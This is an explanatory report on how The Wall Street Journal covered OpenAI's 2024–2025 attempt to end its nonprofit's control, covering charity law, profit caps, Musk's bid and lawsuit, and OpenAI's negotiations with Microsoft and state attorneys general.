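# The Wall Street Journal's coverage of OpenAI's for-profit restructuring and nonprofit control, 2024–2025

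## OpenAI's structure before the plan, and who could block a change

Between September 2024 and October 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* (the Journal), which News Corp owns, reported on an attempt by OpenAI, the California company behind ChatGPT, to end a charity's control of its business. The charity, OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit), was renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. OpenAI's leaders wanted a company in which investors could hold ordinary shares. Charities, legal scholars, former employees and Elon Musk, a co-founder who had started a rival firm, opposed the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, and that October it reached terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have sued it.

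### A charity with a company beneath it

OpenAI's founders incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware on December 8, 2015. A copy of the certificate of incorporation accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the filing that put the nonprofit on California's register of charities. Under the certificate, the corporation funds the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit. It has no stock and does not exist for anyone's private gain. Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and if it dissolves, whatever remains after debts must go to another charity or to a government. The bylaws in the same filing gave the sitting directors the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, so neither donors nor, later, investors could vote a director out.

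Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, puts donations to the nonprofit at $130.5 million. That was far too little for the founders' goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), because progress towards it turned out to depend on computing power. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

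In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and pay employees in something like equity. The nonprofit moved assets into the company in exchange for a capped stake and the right to everything left after all capped returns were paid. OpenAI's lawyers say an independent valuation put the capped stake at the fair market value of the assets.

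The nonprofit's board controlled the business through OpenAI GP LLC, a manager that the nonprofit wholly owned. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes much the same arrangement as late as September 2025. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that put OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, ahead of their own returns. One such contract, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), opens with a warning that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to make one. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

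The nonprofit changed its mission once, in 2020, when it rewrote its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and dropped its earlier aim of making its technology open source. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders asked California to intervene, called that amendment an illegal diversion of charitable assets.

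### The profit cap

The cap for first-round investors was 100 times the amount they invested. Someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, an example TechCrunch used at the time. The investor kept all returns up to that limit and the nonprofit received the rest, so if the stake earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit received $500 million.

OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019 and became by far the largest backer. Fortune (2019) reported that July that Microsoft was not among the investors whose returns were capped at 100 times their investment. A later article from The Fletcher School at Tufts University gives Microsoft a cap of 100 times its initial investment, but Fortune's report is closer to the event and fits other figures better. The petition apparently put Microsoft's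 cap at $92 billion on $13 billion invested, or about sevenfold. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collected the public statements.

The difference matters because everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. With a cap of seven times rather than a hundred, the nonprofit's share begins much sooner, and investors gain much more from removing the cap. Even so, the nonprofit could expect to wait years for its share. The petitioners themselves cited projections that OpenAI would make no profit until 2029, and they complained that on Microsoft's terms the nonprofit would then collect only 2 percent of profits for the foreseeable future.

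### November 2023

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. He cited the nonprofit's full control, the directors' duty to the mission, the board's independent majority, the profit caps, and a rule that reserved governance of AGI for the nonprofit.

Six months later the board used its power to dismiss Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Microsoft had no seat or vote on the board. Investors could see that directors with no obligation to them could remove the person their investment depended on.

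Altman returned within days, and the two sides disagree about why. The petitioners credit threats from Microsoft and from employees with large financial stakes. OpenAI's lawyers agree that virtually all employees backed Altman but say there is "zero support" for the idea that money motivated them. On either account, the board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. A chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* survey argues from cases like this one that the groups around a private AI company may threaten its mission more than its shareholders do.

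### Why a charity's assets cannot simply change hands

A charity has no owner who can sell it and keep the money. Its directors may sell or exchange its assets, but the exchange must serve the charity's purposes, and the proceeds must be used for them. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable foundation have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and that an act which clearly threatens those goals is outside the corporation's powers. California's courts are at least as strict. Under *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a charity must use contributions for the purposes for which it received them, even if another charitable use would also benefit the public.

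Even a fair price might not compensate the nonprofit for giving up control. Not For Private Gain argued that no sum could, because money could no longer buy the nonprofit the same influence over how AGI develops. It compared the case to that of the Hershey school trust in Pennsylvania. In 2002, when the trust wanted to sell its controlling interest in the chocolate company, a court found even a premium for control inadequate. This seems to me the hardest of the critics' points to answer with a valuation.

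OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit's charitable assets consist mainly of its stakes in the capped-profit company, and that nobody had diverted those to private use. They also argued that the California precedents were different. *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), for example, concerned a charity that had allegedly given assets to its own members for nothing, whereas they said OpenAI's nonprofit received fair value in 2019. They left it to Musk's lawsuit to settle whether his early donations created an enforceable charitable trust.

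Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had a claim to oversee OpenAI, although the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. The opening of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites a state statute that gives the office primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, holding charities to their articles of incorporation and protecting their assets. The statute extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

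Attorneys general can enforce these powers by suing. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, pointed out to Bonta's office that it can even ask a court to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. Private opponents had less power. Musk asked California for relator status, which would have let him sue in the attorney general's name, but the office refused in April 2025. In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, the legal scholar Frazier (2025) criticized leaving so large a decision to two state officials, whose offices he thought lacked the resources for it, and proposed a federal charter for leading AI companies instead.

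### Balancing interests and putting the mission first

OpenAI's leaders wanted a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

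Suppose a new model would bring in a lot of revenue but its safety tests are incomplete. Directors with a duty to put the mission first must delay the release if the mission requires it, whatever the cost to investors. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the lost revenue and may either delay or release the model. The law protects either choice if the directors are informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve the decision. These directors owe no duty to the public as beneficiary. Only stockholders who own at least 2 percent of the shares (or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less) can sue over how the directors balance the mission against investors' interests.

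Brockman had written on the forum Hacker News in 2019 that OpenAI did not choose this form because it needed custom rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit.

Not For Private Gain (2025), a May 2025 update by a smaller group of the open letter's signatories, examines whether the nonprofit could keep a PBC to the mission by controlling its votes. A controlling stockholder, they wrote, can ordinarily elect directors, sometimes remove them, and approve or reject fundamental transactions, but it does not manage the company. New directors would have the same duty to balance as the ones they replaced. The attorneys general would also have less oversight, since their authority covers the nonprofit's board and not the PBC's. The signatories acknowledged that these were only the default rules, and that OpenAI could write a mission-first duty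 into the PBC's certificate. The October 2025 settlement did this for safety and security matters.

They also called the PBC's duty to its public benefit toothless, because no reported case showed stockholders enforcing such a duty. Delaware's first ruling on PBC directors' duties, issued on July 29, 2026, gives the critics little reason to change their minds. The corporate lawyers Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that, according to the court, directors who sell control of a PBC need not simply seek the best value for stockholders. That leaves a board free to favor its mission. But the court also dismissed the claims because the statute protects informed and disinterested directors, and the plaintiffs had complained mainly about money, not about neglect of the public benefit.

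### Reading the Journal's coverage

Much of the Journal's reporting on the restructuring relied on unnamed people it described as familiar with the talks. Readers can tell from that description that a source had access, but not whether the source was close to OpenAI, Microsoft, an investor or a state office, all of which had something to gain from a well-timed story. Such reports are better evidence of what the parties were considering at the time than of what they would eventually sign.

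The Journal had covered OpenAI's structure and finances for years. The notes to Not For Private Gain's first letter cite two of its stories. Tomio Geron wrote about the capped-profit company the day OpenAI announced it in 2019, and Keach Hagey and Asa Fitch wrote in February 2024 about Altman's search for trillions of dollars to reshape the chip business.

The Journal's owner, News Corp, had a business deal with OpenAI by the time the restructuring became news. On May 22, 2024, News Corp announced a multiyear agreement that let OpenAI use current and archived articles from its publications, including the Journal, to train models and answer users' questions. The companies would not discuss the deal's length or value, according to the Associated Press report in The Minnesota Star Tribune, *OpenAI to start using news content from News Corp*. The commonly cited figure of more than $250 million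 over five years comes from the Journal itself, which attributed it to people familiar with the matter (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Part of that sum is credits for OpenAI's technology. A commentary in The Japan Times (2024) accepted the figure on the assumption that the Journal was reporting accurately on its owner. A deal worth about $50 million a year is a reason to watch for lenient coverage of OpenAI in the Journal, though readers can't judge from the deal alone whether any particular story was right.

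## September 2024 to May 2025: the plan to end nonprofit control and its withdrawal

### The reports of September 2024

In mid-September 2024, Altman told employees that OpenAI would restructure into a more traditional for-profit company, according to a Fortune report that Meyer and Goldman (2024) recalled later that month in *Mira Murati's exit sets the stage for OpenAI's reinvention*. On September 25, Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the core business would become a PBC outside the control of the nonprofit's board. Under the plan, the nonprofit would keep a minority stake, investors' returns would no longer be capped, and Altman would own shares in OpenAI for the first time. Lawyers and shareholders were still working on the plan, and the nonprofit's nine directors had to approve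 any change. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the nonprofit "is core to our mission and will continue to exist", which did not address whether the nonprofit would keep control.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned the same day, along with two senior research executives. The Journal's Deepa Seetharaman, Berber Jin and Tom Dotan covered the resignations and the restructuring in one story. Daring Fireball's *CTO Mira Murati Abruptly Leaves OpenAI* (2024) quotes its opening, which describes OpenAI as "planning to convert from a nonprofit organization to a for-profit company". Reuters reported more exactly that the charity would remain a charity but lose its power over the company beneath it. OpenAI's lawyers later objected to the word "conversion" for this reason. The notes to *The Big Changes Tearing OpenAI Apart* (2024), an October 1 episode of the Journal's podcast, refer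 to "the decision to become a for-profit corporation", although Reuters' sources had described a plan still under negotiation.

On September 27 the Journal published a longer story, "Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart". According to Slashdot's summary (2024), more than 20 researchers and executives had left that year, and employees complained of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing. In a fuller second-hand account, the technology site Beebom reports that safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, and worked 20-hour days to finish before Google's developer conference. Further tests after the launch suggested that the model exceeded OpenAI's own limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or behavior.

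Fortune's *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported that multiple sources had independently confirmed aspects of the Journal's timeline. The sources also said the safety team had not finished its tests by launch day, though its preliminary view was that OpenAI could release the model. OpenAI disputed the account. It said that it had followed a deliberate process, that GPT-4o rated "medium" for persuasion, and that a flaw in the later tests had produced the higher scores. Both newsrooms' reporting therefore supports the claim that the testing period was short, but OpenAI disputes that GPT-4o broke its safety limit.

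The Journal reported that Altman had told Greg Brockman to take his leave of absence that August, and a source similarly told Fortune that colleagues had "voluntold" him. OpenAI said the decision was entirely Brockman's.

The nonprofit had full legal control in May 2024, but this did not give the safety team more time. The GPT-4o story therefore does not show what OpenAI would be like without nonprofit control. Current and former employees disagreed about the plan to end that control. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had left that spring, wrote that she had joined partly because of the nonprofit's governance and the profit cap, and that removing them was a step in the wrong direction. Some current staff told Fortune they welcomed the change and expected fewer internal fights.

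### The two-year condition

OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round on October 2, 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion. It needed the money because it expected to lose more than $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.6 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia* (2024).

The investors bought convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares if certain conditions are met. Reuters reported that OpenAI had to take the business out of the nonprofit board's control and remove the cap on returns. If it did not do so within two years, investors could reclaim their money or renegotiate the valuation. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) also reported the right to a refund. Computing's *OpenAI's record funding round comes with strings attached* relays the Journal's report that investors could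 withdraw their funding if OpenAI failed to become fully for-profit. The Peak, a business newsletter, relayed a New York Times report, based on documents, that the funding would "convert to debt" after two years. These accounts are consistent, since a convertible note that never converts is a debt that OpenAI has to repay.

Renegotiation could also shrink the stakes of OpenAI's other shareholders. heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* explains that on the agreed terms the notes would convert into a little over 4 percent of the shares. If OpenAI missed the deadline and the investors negotiated the valuation down to $100 billion, the same $6.6 billion would buy 6.6 percent.

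OpenAI's lawyers confirmed the substance of these reports in their May 2025 letter to California's attorney general. They wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of OpenAI's structure, and that the investments it secured were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". By then OpenAI had also agreed to a larger round, led by the Japanese group SoftBank, with an earlier deadline.

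The condition bound OpenAI but not the officials who could block the change. The Journal's "OpenAI's Complex Path to Becoming a For-Profit Company" addressed this difficulty. According to a short summary on UCLA Law's page of the same title, a plan meant to simplify OpenAI would be "enormously complex" to carry out. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who specializes in nonprofits, similarly told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2024), that the transaction would be "extraordinary" but not impossible.

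### Meta's letter to California

On December 6, 2024, a deputy of California's attorney general wrote to OpenAI to ask how it planned to restructure, how it would transfer the charity's assets and what those assets were worth. The deputy requested answers by January 8. CalMatters, a California news organization, later reported the letter.

Meta, whose AI models compete with OpenAI's, wrote to the attorney general six days later and urged him to stop the change. The Journal reported the letter on December 13, and Jaiswal summarized its story for Reuters in *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit*. Meta warned of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley". It argued that if OpenAI's business model was valid, investors in a nonprofit would get the same profits as ordinary investors and tax write-offs as well. Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI’s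 for-profit conversion too* quotes Meta's prediction of start-ups that are "notionally charitable until they are potentially profitable".

This is mostly wrong about OpenAI's investors, because nobody got both a tax deduction and a stake in the company for the same money. Donors to the nonprofit could claim a deduction but received no shares. People who invested in the capped-profit company were buying a stake in it, which is not a charitable gift. OpenAI's lawyers told California that Microsoft had never funded the nonprofit directly and had invested in the capped-profit company, as other investors had.

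A narrower version of Meta's argument still holds, although Meta's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims. Tax-deductible gifts paid for OpenAI's early research, and the nonprofit later moved assets into the company. If the nonprofit now gave up its rights for too little, the company's investors would profit from gifts that taxpayers had subsidized.

In a statement that Reuters printed with its summary, Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, said any restructuring would ensure that the nonprofit "receives full value for its current stake in the OpenAI for-profit". He did not promise the nonprofit anything in return for giving up control.

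### The December plan and the price

OpenAI first confirmed the plan publicly in a blog post on December 27, 2024. Hays (2024), in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, reported that the business would probably become a Delaware PBC and that the nonprofit would continue without a controlling role. OpenAI said it needed "more capital than we imagined" and that investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". CalMatters was more cautious, writing that OpenAI had stopped short of saying it would move control into the for-profit. Hays' reading matches the plan that Reuters' sources had described in September 2024 and that OpenAI withdrew in May 2025.

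Under this plan, the nonprofit would exchange its old financial rights for shares in the new company and give up control. The dispute over price was largely about whether anyone had to pay for that control.

Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* cited reports from late 2024 that OpenAI planned to give the nonprofit a stake worth around $37.5 billion, or about 24 percent of the company's $157 billion valuation. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, wanted a payment for control itself. The day before the October funding round, he put that premium at $30 billion or more, according to CalMatters, and he wanted it to go to a charity entirely separate from OpenAI. He cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. OpenAI's lawyers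 responded that actions against health nonprofits of that period relied on statutes specific to health care, and that OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting at all.

OpenAI's value rose quickly during the debate. Weissman's $30 billion was about 19 percent of the company's valuation in October 2024, but 10 percent by April 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had finalized a round at $300 billion. A fixed sum that seemed generous could therefore seem too low within months. Payment in shares avoids that problem because the nonprofit's holding rises in value with the company, but it also ties the nonprofit's wealth to the success of a business it might one day need to restrain.

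### Musk's bid

In February 2025 Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, a figure OpenAI confirmed in its letter to California. The bid was about 62 percent of OpenAI's October valuation and 2.6 times the $37.5 billion stake that OpenAI was reportedly considering for the nonprofit. The comparison is rough, but in either transaction the nonprofit would have given up its economic interests and its control. OpenAI could hardly call $37.5 billion "full value" without explaining why it had turned down so much more. The nonprofits and labor groups that petitioned California in April cited the bid when they asked for a proper valuation.

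OpenAI called the bid a sham and a "gambit" to disrupt its fundraising, and it had some grounds. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and might have paid extra to slow OpenAI down. His lawyers also said he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. For both reasons, the offer is weak evidence of a market price.

The nonprofit's directors also had a good non-financial reason to refuse Musk's $97.4 billion offer, since they could say that selling to him would damage the mission. But if they gave that reason, they had to show why the mission allowed them to give up control to other investors for less.

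The bid may also have made nonprofit control more attractive to OpenAI's leaders. That month, the Financial Times reported that they were considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, which could block a hostile takeover.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk first sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court on February 29, 2024, and brought a new case in federal court that August. He accused them of breaking OpenAI's founding commitments by putting profit before the public good. In November 2024 he asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the restructuring until the trial. At a hearing in February 2025 she called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch, and the recapitalization went ahead before the case reached a jury.

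In April 2025 OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of bad-faith tactics to slow it down. Twelve former employees asked the court to hear their view that nonprofit control had been essential to OpenAI's strategy and recruitment. On May 1 the judge dismissed Musk's claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty and let claims of fraud and unjust enrichment continue. OpenAI withdrew its plan four days later, but Musk's lawyer said the suit would go on.

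The trial opened in April 2026. By then Musk, who had given OpenAI about $44 million, had asked the court to award any damages to OpenAI's charity and to remove Altman from the board. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the amount at stake at $150 billion. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late.

Because the verdict was about timing, it did not settle whether the 2024 plan would have been lawful. The best-known testimony, from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, is also little help in judging the Journal's reporting on that plan. Nadella testified that Musk had never complained to him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment. This is evidence of how Musk behaved while Microsoft was investing, but hardly any evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended in September 2024.

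### The April letter and the May decision

Two groups of critics wrote to the attorneys general in April 2025 with different aims. The petitioners of April 9 were mainly concerned with money. One of them told TIME that they did not oppose the conversion and wanted only to preserve the charitable assets. Not For Private Gain, a letter dated April 17, called for the nonprofit to keep control, whatever price it was offered for giving it up.

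Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that the letter had more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They argued that the directors carry out their duty to the public mainly by controlling how OpenAI develops and governs AGI, so giving up that control would threaten the charity's purpose and put the company beyond the attorneys general's reach. They asked the two officials to halt the restructuring and demand more information. They also quoted OpenAI's leaders praising the same safeguards in 2023.

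OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the nonprofit would grow stronger as the business grew, and said that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, a rival that is itself a PBC. The group answered that none of the former employees who signed worked at Anthropic.

On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Altman said the decision followed talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general's offices. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* that the business would still become a PBC and remove its profit cap. The nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would probably be its own board members at first. Taylor would not say how large a stake the nonprofit would hold. California's attorney general said his review was continuing.

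News organizations differed over how much had changed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Overhaul Is Far From Being a Done Deal* (2025) described a plan "partly walked back", but also said the decision effectively preserved how OpenAI operated. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) stressed that investors had gained because a PBC puts no limit on their returns. Axios expected OpenAI to keep the tens of billions of dollars that depended on a restructuring, provided it met its deadlines. This seems hard to reconcile with Reuters' account of the October 2024 notes, which made the end of nonprofit control a condition. Either the investors were willing to relax that condition or it mattered less to them than ordinary shares with uncapped returns. Altman said the new structure was "well over the bar" for raising money.

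### What the decision left open

OpenAI's lawyers gave California more detail on May 15. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The PBC would need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission, sell the company or otherwise transfer control. The nonprofit would receive a "substantial" equity stake and access to the PBC's technology and staff in exchange for its old economic interests.

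The lawyers also accused the April 9 petitioners of a misconception, saying it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. OpenAI had dropped that proposal by May 15, but it had not yet done so when the petitioners wrote. The lawyers' letter dates the board's decision to reverse course to "this month".

In May, some of the April signatories published a follow-up comparing six safeguards under the existing structure, the original plan and the May 5 plan. They assumed Delaware's default rules would apply wherever OpenAI had announced nothing more specific.

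| Safeguard | Existing structure | Original plan | Plan of May 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No | Not by default |
| Leaders have a duty to that purpose which the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | Not by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap and the nonprofit owns the excess | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
| OpenAI commits to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
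| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | Not by default | Not by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that nears AGI first, and help it | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

In the May 15 letter, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit's board would keep its independent majority. They also settled whether the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors, a power that Not For Private Gain called the most fundamental one to secure.

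The critics' first request was for a mission-first duty in the PBC's certificate. They also asked OpenAI either to give the nonprofit powers at least as strong as those it already had, protected from later dilution, or to set up another independent way to enforce the mission. In their letter, the lawyers offered no such duty and wrote only that the PBC's directors would balance interests as Delaware law requires. If the same people sat on both boards, they would have to put the mission first as directors of the charity and weigh it against profit as directors of the company. The lawyers also gave no figure for the nonprofit's stake, which OpenAI set at 26 percent that October.

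## May to October 2025: Microsoft, investors' deadlines and the report of leaving California

OpenAI decided on May 5 to leave the nonprofit in control, but Microsoft still had to approve the restructuring. Up to half of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing it by the end of the year.

### Microsoft's veto and SoftBank's deadline

Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI and was the biggest holdout among its investors, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Said to Be Key Holdout for OpenAI Restructuring Plan* (2025), published on the evening of OpenAI's announcement. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Microsoft wanted to be sure that any new structure protected its investment. OpenAI replied that it expected to settle the details "in the near future", according to the financial news site TipRanks, but settling them took almost six months.

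The central question was how many shares Microsoft should get in exchange for its old claim on OpenAI's profits. The Irish Times (2025), carrying a Financial Times report, wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI were also rewriting their wider contract so that OpenAI could one day sell shares to the public and Microsoft could keep its access to OpenAI's models.

SoftBank's terms gave OpenAI a deadline for restructuring. Under the agreement of March 31, described in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion more in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 or, in certain circumstances, early 2026. SoftBank planned for other investors to provide up to $10 billion of the total.

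A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out its profits, so SoftBank's published condition concerned how profits would be divided and did not mention nonprofit control. This helps explain how OpenAI could still expect SoftBank's money after May, when it dropped its plan to end that control.

### The Journal's June report on the talks

On June 16 the Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior. They might ask federal regulators to review the contract for antitrust violations and run a public campaign, according to Reuters' summary, *OpenAI executives have discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior, WSJ reports* (Nishant and Gomes, 2025). Thurrott's *OpenAI May Raise the Antitrust Weapon Against its Partner Microsoft* quotes the Journal's sources as saying the executives viewed this as a "nuclear option", and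 that Microsoft wanted a larger stake than OpenAI would give.

The companies also disagreed about Windsurf, an AI coding start-up that OpenAI was buying for $3 billion. Microsoft's contract gave it access to OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI did not want Microsoft to get Windsurf's technology because Microsoft sold a competing product. OpenAI also wanted to sell its models through cloud services other than Microsoft's Azure. In a joint statement to the Journal, the companies said that talks were continuing and that they were optimistic.

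Reuters' summary confirms what the Journal published, but it is not independent evidence that the executives had this discussion. The Financial Times had its own sources for the strain between the companies. Two days after the Journal's story, it reported that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract, which gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft prepared to abandon high stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports* (2025). Pakistan Today's *Microsoft considers ending talks with OpenAI over equity disagreement* says the two sides had discussed stakes of 20 to 49 percent. Heise's *Microsoft wants to sit out the contract with OpenAI until 2030*, also citing the Financial Times, adds that the companies were still talking almost daily and that Microsoft expected a good outcome.

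Both newspapers described threats that could help one side in the negotiation, so sources on either side had reason to leak them. Carrying out either threat would also have had drawbacks for the side making it. A federal review could easily have lasted past SoftBank's deadline, and OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's consent. Microsoft could wait longer, but its money would have stayed in a company that was struggling to raise more.

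### Who decides that AGI has arrived

Under the existing contract, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The Information reported that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to remove this clause and that OpenAI refused, according to a Reuters summary in The Sun Malaysia.

The Decoder, a technology site, says the companies added a second test when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to, which were then $92 billion for Microsoft. The AI did not have to earn the money first, but Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation. The Decoder also relays the Journal's report that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030.

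These clauses gave the nonprofit's board a power over Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, that was separate from electing directors. If the board found that OpenAI had reached AGI, it could end Microsoft's access to what might be the most valuable technology OpenAI would ever make.

On September 11, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a "non-binding" preliminary agreement without giving its terms (OpenAI, 2025). Taylor said the same day that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth at least $100 billion, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) reported. That was slightly more than Musk had bid in February. The nonprofit would also keep control. The AGI clause remained uncertain, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations*.

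The companies signed a final agreement in October. The right-hand column below follows the terms that Microsoft (2025) published on October 28.

| Subject | Earlier contract | Agreement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial interest | A capped share of profits | About 27 percent of the PBC, worth about $135 billion |
| Deciding that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel must verify it |
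| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2030, ending earlier if OpenAI reaches AGI | Through 2032, including models made after AGI |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | None before 2030, as the Journal reported | Allowed, alone or with partners |
| OpenAI's computing | Microsoft has a right of first refusal to supply it | No such right, but OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Azure services |

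Microsoft's 27 percent stake would have been 32.5 percent without the shares that went to investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds. ITPro's *OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had offered Microsoft about a third of the new company in exchange for Microsoft's rights to future profits. If that offer left out the new investors' shares, Microsoft got roughly what OpenAI had offered by June.

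Microsoft gained more on access to the technology. The panel's verdict would no longer end its rights to models and products. But the verdict would end the companies' revenue-sharing arrangement, Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers, and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. OpenAI gained more freedom to choose its cloud suppliers, and the agreement removed a 2019 restriction on raising capital, according to Fortune (2025).

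The October agreement reduced the nonprofit's control in a way that was easy to miss amid the attention to board seats and share percentages. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that the structure reserved governance of AGI for the nonprofit. Under the agreement, the nonprofit's board could no longer decide alone whether AGI existed, and Microsoft would have the resulting models for years either way.

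The panel's role lasted only until April 2026, when the companies made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and fixed OpenAI's revenue-share payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the companies' successive statements, concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reached the same conclusion.

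### The California coalition and Blue Cross

OpenAI also faced opposition in California. On January 29, 2025, foundations and nonprofits led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity wrote to Bonta. Their letter, San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), argued that moving OpenAI's operations into a PBC would break state law, because a charity must use all its assets for charitable purposes.

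Taken literally, this argument rules out any public benefit corporation, no matter how much the nonprofit receives. But the coalition would accept a restructuring if an independent valuation and independent governance protected the charitable assets.

More than 50 organizations signed the coalition's formal petition in April, and the Journal put the number above 60 in September. The signatories included unions such as United Domestic Workers and the Teamsters' public affairs council in California. They asked Bonta to calculate the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and make OpenAI transfer that amount to independent charities, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. The coalition valued the assets at up to $300 billion, but that was the whole company's valuation, including investors' stakes, so the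 nonprofit's share must have been smaller.

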